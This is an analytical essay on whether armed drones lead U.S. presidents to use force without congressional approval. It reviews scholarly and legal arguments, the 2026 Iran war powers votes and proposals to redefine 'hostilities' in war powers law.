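Carpenter asked for evidence that countries with standoff weapons get into more military disputes than similar countries without them. Similar countries are hard to find because states that face terrorism or territorial disputes are more likely to seek armed drones, and they would probably use force more often even without them. In a simple comparison, fighting caused by these threats would look like an effect of the drones.

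Comparing each country with itself before and after it acquires drones removes only some of this bias. A government that expects a war may buy drones to prepare for it, in which case the war follows the purchase but was not caused by it.

Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, used a version of the before-and-after method on 18 countries. They found that armed drone programs were associated with significant reductions in terrorism. But they measured terrorism, which could fall whether a country used force more often, less often or as often as before.

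Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) report in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* that the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023. But a government that replaces its jets with drones adds to this count without fighting any more than before.

Schwartz, Chin and Bartos also argue that drones make it politically easier for foreign governments to intervene in civil wars, because using them risks fewer casualties. They note that China has hesitated to commit troops in Myanmar but has supplied the military government with drones, and that Iran and the United Arab Emirates have armed opposite sides in Sudan. These cases support the general idea that low risk encourages intervention, but they are weaker evidence for Singer's idea that drones free leaders from voters and legislatures, because none of these governments has to win a competitive national election.

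Wars between states are just as hard to interpret. Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* cites the large role of armed drones in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine as a sign that they make conflict tempting. An article in War on the Rocks argues that surveillance drones could calm some border disputes by making surprise attacks harder. A list of wars is not enough to show which view is right, because it omits disputes in which both sides had drones but did not fight.

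A stronger test would look at countries that obtained drones for reasons unrelated to their own plans. After 2011, for example, China's entry into the export market made armed drones much easier for non-democracies to buy. Researchers could compare countries that gained access this way with countries that faced similar threats but did not gain access. This comparison still would not show how drones affect democracies, which are Singer's subject.

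### What the evidence says about Congress

A popular operation should be easier to get through a vote, so more support for drone strikes might give a president less reason to avoid Congress. Support alone therefore does not show that presidents are bypassing Congress. Singer needs evidence that presidents ask for approval less often when no Americans are at risk, and that Congress lets them act without it.

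The closest survey evidence comes from Schneider and Macdonald, who had some respondents read that lawmakers agreed a strike was legal and others read that lawmakers were divided. Those who read about the division were more likely to reject any strike, but no more likely to prefer drones to crewed aircraft. So the public did not seem to care less about the law when the aircraft had no pilot. But reading that lawmakers were divided raised support for drone strikes by seven points among Republicans and lowered it by ten among Democrats.

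Libya and the boat strikes are better evidence, because in both cases officials used the safety of American forces as a legal reason to continue without a vote in Congress. But neither case shows what the president would have done without drones. So Carpenter's question, whether the technology caused the problem or made an old trend more obvious, remains open.

Carpenter's doubts about two other claims still seem justified. The CIA's drone campaign did blur civilian and military roles, but she noted that Singer had found similar blurring elsewhere in his earlier work on private military companies. The armed forces also fly armed drones, as they did over Libya, so using drones does not require putting civilians in charge of an air campaign. Carpenter called the idea that public debate prevents war "simplistic at best". Congress debated the invasion of Iraq in 2002 and approved it.

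| Carpenter's claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standoff weapons make conflict more likely | Untested | People are readier to send drones, but the cross-national studies do not isolate the effect on how often states fight |
| They blur civilian and military roles | Doubtful | The blurring has other causes, and the armed forces fly drones too |
| They lead leaders to skip public debate | Untested | Libya and the boat strikes fit, but there is no comparison with similar crewed operations |
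| Public debate makes conflict less likely | Doubtful | Legislatures also approve wars, and the drone studies do not address the point |
| Danger to a country's own citizens restrains war | Supported, but weakly | The effect on public support is small, and it disappeared when weather determined the weapon |

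## Whether drones or Congress are to blame, and what to change

Most of Singer's critics agreed that presidents were using force without a vote in Congress, but they disagreed with him about the cause. If presidents did this before armed drones existed, or if Congress gave its power away, drones deserve less of the blame than Singer gave them.

### The history of undeclared wars

The most detailed historical reply is an unsigned CNAS post from December 2012, which argues that the close bond Singer described between Americans and their wars is largely a myth. The United States never formally declared war on the Indian nations it fought, and Congress made those wars legitimate simply by recognizing the fighting and funding it. The burning of Washington in 1814 did not lead to a draft. A standing navy with its own marines let presidents send small expeditions abroad with little political risk,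 and the post argues that this weakened the old barriers to war more than drones have.

Secret air forces are also older than drones. Before the United States entered the Second World War, President Roosevelt approved a plan to send dozens of aircraft to China to fight Japan, which the government funded through a contractor. Americans would remember the group, known as the Flying Tigers, as a covert war if Japan had not attacked Pearl Harbor. The CIA later ran air forces for Cubans and Congolese. All of these aircraft had pilots, so CNAS concludes that secrecy did more than robots to make force politically easier to use.

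The Barbary Wars are a weaker example because Congress approved the fighting, even though it didn't declare war. In 1801 President Jefferson sent warships against Tripoli, citing a law that funded the navy. He hesitated to go beyond defense and limited retaliation, and Congress then passed statutes that authorized more. *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) treats the episode as a case of a president deferring to Congress.

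Druck offers the best defense of Singer on this point. He argues that presidents faced strong opposition when wars had costs he calls "traditional", such as a draft, heavy casualties and rationing. More than three million soldiers served in the Civil War. When the draft lottery began in New York in July 1863, three days of rioting caused more than 100 casualties. Lincoln's Democratic opponents called him a dictator. During the Vietnam War, support for withdrawal rose from 13 percent in 1964 to 73 percent in 1972, and Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973.

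Neither example shows that the risk of casualties prevents wars. The Civil War continued for almost two years after the riots, and Congress acted on Vietnam only after more than 50,000 American deaths. Conscription also drove much of the anger, and the United States ended the draft in 1973, long before it had armed drones.

Smaller losses among volunteers seem to have had little effect. CNAS notes that at least 17 Americans died in the counterterrorism mission in the Philippines that began after September 2001. The press reported the deaths, but no backlash followed. Druck's history therefore supports the claim that heavy losses can turn the public and Congress against a war already under way, which is narrower than Singer's claim. Drones did not remove that restraint from the campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen, because crewed aircraft would probably not have suffered heavy losses there either.

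### Congress's share of the blame

Joshua Foust wrote in The Atlantic that critics should blame Congress, "not remote-controlled airplanes, for limitless militarism". He agreed that the president's free hand was a grave threat to democracy, but he saw drones as only one of the tools a president could use to kill people and thought the larger problem was that Congress had given him the authority. Carpenter quoted Foust in her post on Duck of Minerva.

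Druck supplies much of the evidence for this view, even though he sympathizes with Singer. In 1982 President Reagan sent 800 troops to Lebanon, where Marines exchanged fire with militiamen, without reporting to Congress. A year later he invaded Grenada with 1,900 US troops, and Congress could not agree to declare that the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock was running. President Clinton sent more than 20,000 troops to Haiti in 1994 without congressional approval. All three operations put Americans on the ground, and Congress still did not enforce the resolution.

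Druck attributes this to politicians' incentives. A vote on war is risky, so members of Congress wait to see how the public reacts, then go along with successes and investigate failures. In 1975, liberals in Congress praised President Ford's operation to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a captured American merchant ship, although he had informed Congress only afterward.

Singer's argument could still be partly right under that explanation. If Congress acts only after a visible failure, a weapon that prevents one such failure, the death or capture of a crew, makes Congress less likely to act. Drones would then worsen an existing weakness.

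The blogger Crispin Burke, who wrote as Starbuck, saw the same pattern in the "Tomahawk diplomacy" of the 1990s, when presidents fired cruise missiles at distant enemies. He acknowledged that a drone can stay over a battlefield for hours or days and hit small, moving targets, but he considered it just another precise standoff weapon.

The difference matters more for war powers than Burke allowed. A salvo of cruise missiles is over long before the 60th day, while drones make it practical to hunt individuals for years. But drones are not the only way to do this. CNAS notes that the United States used naval guns, gunships and helicopters in Somalia for years before it fired missiles from drones there, and that it also bombed Yemen with cruise missiles and, probably, crewed F-15E jets. Neither country could do much to threaten American aircraft, so fear of losing pilots is a poor explanation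 for the switch to drones.

### The moral objection

In *Peter Singer Is Not Peter Singer*, Kenneth Anderson (2012), a law professor at American University, objects on moral grounds to the idea that precise weapons are bad because they free leaders to use force more easily. He was answering a Huffington Post article by Todd Brewster, and he first corrected its attribution of *Wired for War* to the Princeton philosopher Peter Singer instead of P. W. Singer.

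Anderson argued that precise weapons spare civilians, American troops, and even enemy soldiers whom the military no longer needs to attack. Withholding the weapons would put all of them in more danger in the hope that this would make leaders hesitate, which would treat them as "mere means – hostages, in a word". He wrote that the moral course is to deal with leaders and their powers directly.

Anderson's objection is a strong argument against banning drones to restrain presidents, but Singer never proposed that. A person can welcome a weapon that saves lives, notice that it has also removed an obstacle to war, and look for another obstacle that puts nobody in danger, such as a required vote in Congress. Still, the objection brings out an uncomfortable implication of Singer's article, that if the condolence letter ever restrained presidents, it did so because soldiers died.

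Anderson also assumed that leaders would fight with cruder weapons if they had no drones. David Cortright, a peace researcher, and Benjamin Wittes, a legal commentator, had debated that assumption a month earlier, in January 2012. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh*, Cortright accepted that drones can spare civilians but thought the more important question was whether to use force at all. He argued that neither conventional bombing nor commando raids were feasible along Pakistan's border with Afghanistan, so without drones American leaders would have had to deal with the militants there by nonmilitary means.

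Wittes, who with Ritika Singh had written the essay Cortright was answering, called this naive in *The Droneless Counterfactual*. He argued that leaders may consider a ground operation unthinkable only because they have a less risky option, and might accept the risk if that option disappeared. He expected that American involvement in Pakistan without drones would have been "messier, greater, and bloodier on both sides".

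Neither Singer nor Wittes could prove what would have happened without drones. The record in Somalia and Yemen supports Wittes, because the United States also used other weapons in both countries. The evidence from Pakistan is less clear. CNAS attributes the use of drones there to what the Pakistani government would tolerate, and the strikes often slowed when relations with Washington were bad, so Pakistan might have refused crewed bombers. If Wittes is right, drones replaced a larger war, which counts against Singer's claim that they make the use of force more common. But Congress would have found a larger war harder to ignore, so Singer could still be right about the missing debate.

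### The 2026 Iran war as a test

The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, with US and Israeli strikes. Congress never authorized it, and Americans died in it, so it shows how much casualties restrain a president who does not avoid them. By the end of October, the Pentagon had counted 23 US deaths (Frank, 2026, *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23*). Enemy fire had killed 11 of them and wounded another 865 service members. Six of the other 12 died when a refueling tanker crashed in Iraq.

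In 2012 Singer wrote that, under a new standard already in place, presidents needed approval only for operations that put Americans in harm's way. President Trump went further in the Iran war by acting without approval even though the operation put Americans in harm's way. On May 1, as the 60-day limit arrived, he told Congress that hostilities had "terminated" with a ceasefire on April 7 and that the two sides had not exchanged fire since.

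Just Security rejects this on the facts as well as the law. The United States was still blockading Iranian ports, and on April 19 a US destroyer had fired on an Iranian ship, which Marines then seized. On May 5 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. When the United States renewed its attacks in July, Trump claimed they began a new conflict with its own 60-day clock, according to *As Trump Renews Assault on Iran, Dems Prepare Another War Powers Resolution* (2026), from Representative Larson's office.

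Congress voted on the war many times. These were the main votes from June onward on measures to end it:

| 2026 | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| June | Passed | Passed the same resolution, 50–48 |
| July | Passed, 214–208 | Rejected a separate measure |
| September | Passed, 220–204 | Rejected, 49–50 |
| November | No vote that month | Rejected a House-passed measure, 48–51 |

*US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that the June resolution was the first of its kind to pass both chambers since 1973. It was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. Under the War Powers Resolution, such a vote is enough to force a withdrawal. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot bind the executive branch without giving the president a chance to sign or veto the measure. Trump called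 the vote "poorly timed and meaningless", and the White House said the resolution had no force of law and had passed only because two Republican senators were absent.

The deaths of American troops had no obvious effect on the voting. Four died days before the House vote on July 23, but Roll Call's *Resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war approved in House* (2026) reports that only four Republicans supported the measure. Four had also done so in the previous vote. *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that seven House Republicans supported the September measure. By then the war had lasted longer, and PBS News' *Senate to vote on war powers resolution to halt military action* (2026) described gas prices as upending the midterm elections.

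Republicans suffered sweeping defeats in those elections on November 3. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, attributed the result to unhappiness with the war and higher food and fuel prices. Sixteen days later the Senate rejected another House-passed measure, with only three Republicans voting for it, one fewer than in September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*. Most of the newly elected members had not yet taken their seats, so the vote does not show how much the election will change Congress.

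The role of prices is a problem for Druck's argument as well as Singer's. Writing about Libya, Druck called the economic costs of a war "too nebulous to cause any major controversy". He meant the cost to taxpayers, which few people notice, but drivers see the price of fuel every week. Even a war fought entirely by drones could become unpopular if it raised fuel prices.

Governments can also make casualties less visible. In late July, the Pentagon's official count of deaths in the Iran war stopped including the four troops who had just died (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Pentagon's official Iran war death toll no longer lists 4 troops killed*, 2026). By October, the Pentagon was listing deaths since July 7 under a separate heading, "Overseas Operations". Anyone who looked only at the count for the original operation would have seen 15 deaths instead of 23.

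Casualties may still have made some difference. Both chambers voted to end the Iran war, but they never did so for the boat strikes, which put no Americans at risk. Singer would expect this difference, although the Iran war was also far larger and more expensive. At most, American deaths helped produce a majority against the war after it had started, and that majority could not end it.

This result also complicates Foust's view. *The Senate's failure to rein in Trump on Iran* (Healy, 2026) places the war in a long history of Congress giving up its powers, and the later Senate votes fit that description. But in June a majority of each chamber acted. Congress would have needed two-thirds of each chamber to overcome a veto and make its decision binding.

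### Changing the law instead of the weapon

People who disagreed about drones nearly agreed on a remedy. Anderson wanted to deal with leaders' powers directly, and Carpenter suggested in 2012 that Congress update the War Powers Resolution. Singer defended the constitutional role of Congress and did not object to the weapon itself. Just Security proposes changing the law to define "hostilities", shorten the deadline, and cut off money automatically when the deadline passes.

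Congress has already interpreted "hostilities" broadly. The Quaker lobbying group FCNL cites a 2019 resolution that counted refueling other countries' warplanes over Yemen as hostilities, and a 2020 resolution that counted the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Trump vetoed both, so neither became law.

The National Security Powers Act, which Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced in 2021, would define hostilities in statute as any use of lethal or potentially lethal force by or against US forces, in any domain, even if the force is remote or intermittent. A strike would count as hostilities even when nobody can shoot back, which would defeat the main argument for the boat strikes. The reference to intermittent force is aimed at presidents who treat each clash as a separate event.

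According to a summary from Senator Chris Murphy's office, the plan would also require presidents to consult congressional leaders and obtain authorization before using force, make every authorization expire automatically, and cut off funding for unauthorized operations after a set number of days. The funding rule matters most after the events of June 2026, because the president would need a majority of Congress to keep paying for a war, whereas opponents now need two-thirds to stop one.

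The think tank R Street welcomed the bill in *National Security Powers Act would restore vital division of powers*, but it did not become law. The Nation's *New Legislation Could Limit the President's Control of Foreign Policy* explains that the bill also covers arms sales and emergency powers, including sanctions. This wider scope gives a president more reasons to veto it. Just Security considers any broad reform unlikely while Trump is in office, because it would probably need a veto-proof majority.

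There are other objections to a broad definition:

- **It may be too broad.** A single warning shot could count as potentially lethal force. The deadline deals with part of this problem, since most minor clashes end long before it arrives.
- **Presidents may call it unconstitutional.** The Trump White House already says this about the War Powers Resolution. However, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 1980 that Congress could, as a general matter, impose a 60-day limit.
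- **It would miss Singer's main example.** Redefining "hostilities" would not by itself bring the CIA under a law about the armed forces, and the 2001 authorization would still have covered the strikes in Pakistan. An automatic expiry date would have forced a new vote on that authorization.

Any new definition of hostilities also needs careful wording. In January 2026, Representative Melanie Stansbury offered an amendment on military action in the Western Hemisphere. *Amendment to H.R. 7148* (Stansbury, 2026) defines hostilities as confrontations with "active exchanges of fire" and those that would violate another nation's sovereignty or US national security. The first part repeats language that the executive branch has used since 1975 to narrow the law. A president could argue that a drone strike on a smuggling boat in international waters met neither part.

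Congress can use its control of spending without passing a new statute. Just Security points out that a bill for extra war funding needs 60 votes in the Senate, and 47 senators had already voted to end the Iran war by March. A minority of senators could therefore block the money without overcoming a veto. This is slower than an automatic cutoff because the military can keep fighting for some time with funds it already has.

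### Cyber operations and autonomous weapons

Singer meant his argument to cover cyberweapons such as Stuxnet as well as drones. Cyberattacks fit its first part well, because they rarely endanger the attacker's forces and governments usually keep them secret. But Stuxnet damaged machines without killing anyone, so it might fall outside even the broad definition in the National Security Powers Act.

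There is a case for treating cyberattacks differently from airstrikes. After Iran shot down the Global Hawk in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of airstrikes. If a cyberattack had required the same approval as a bombing, Trump would have had less reason to choose it.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, would add little to Singer's point about casualties, because drone pilots are already safe. But they could let a president carry out larger campaigns without risking troops. A drone campaign today needs pilots and analysts for its aircraft, and autonomy would let a small staff run many more aircraft.

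Machines that operate without service members could open another gap in the War Powers Resolution, which applies when a president sends the "United States Armed Forces" into hostilities. Officials argued in 2025 that the law did not cover service members who were out of danger. A later administration could argue that these machines are not "forces" at all. Defining hostilities by the force used, instead of the danger to Americans, would make that argument much harder.

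Requiring a person to approve each attack would not solve this problem. People approved the drone strikes in Libya one by one, and the campaign still continued past the deadline without a vote in Congress.
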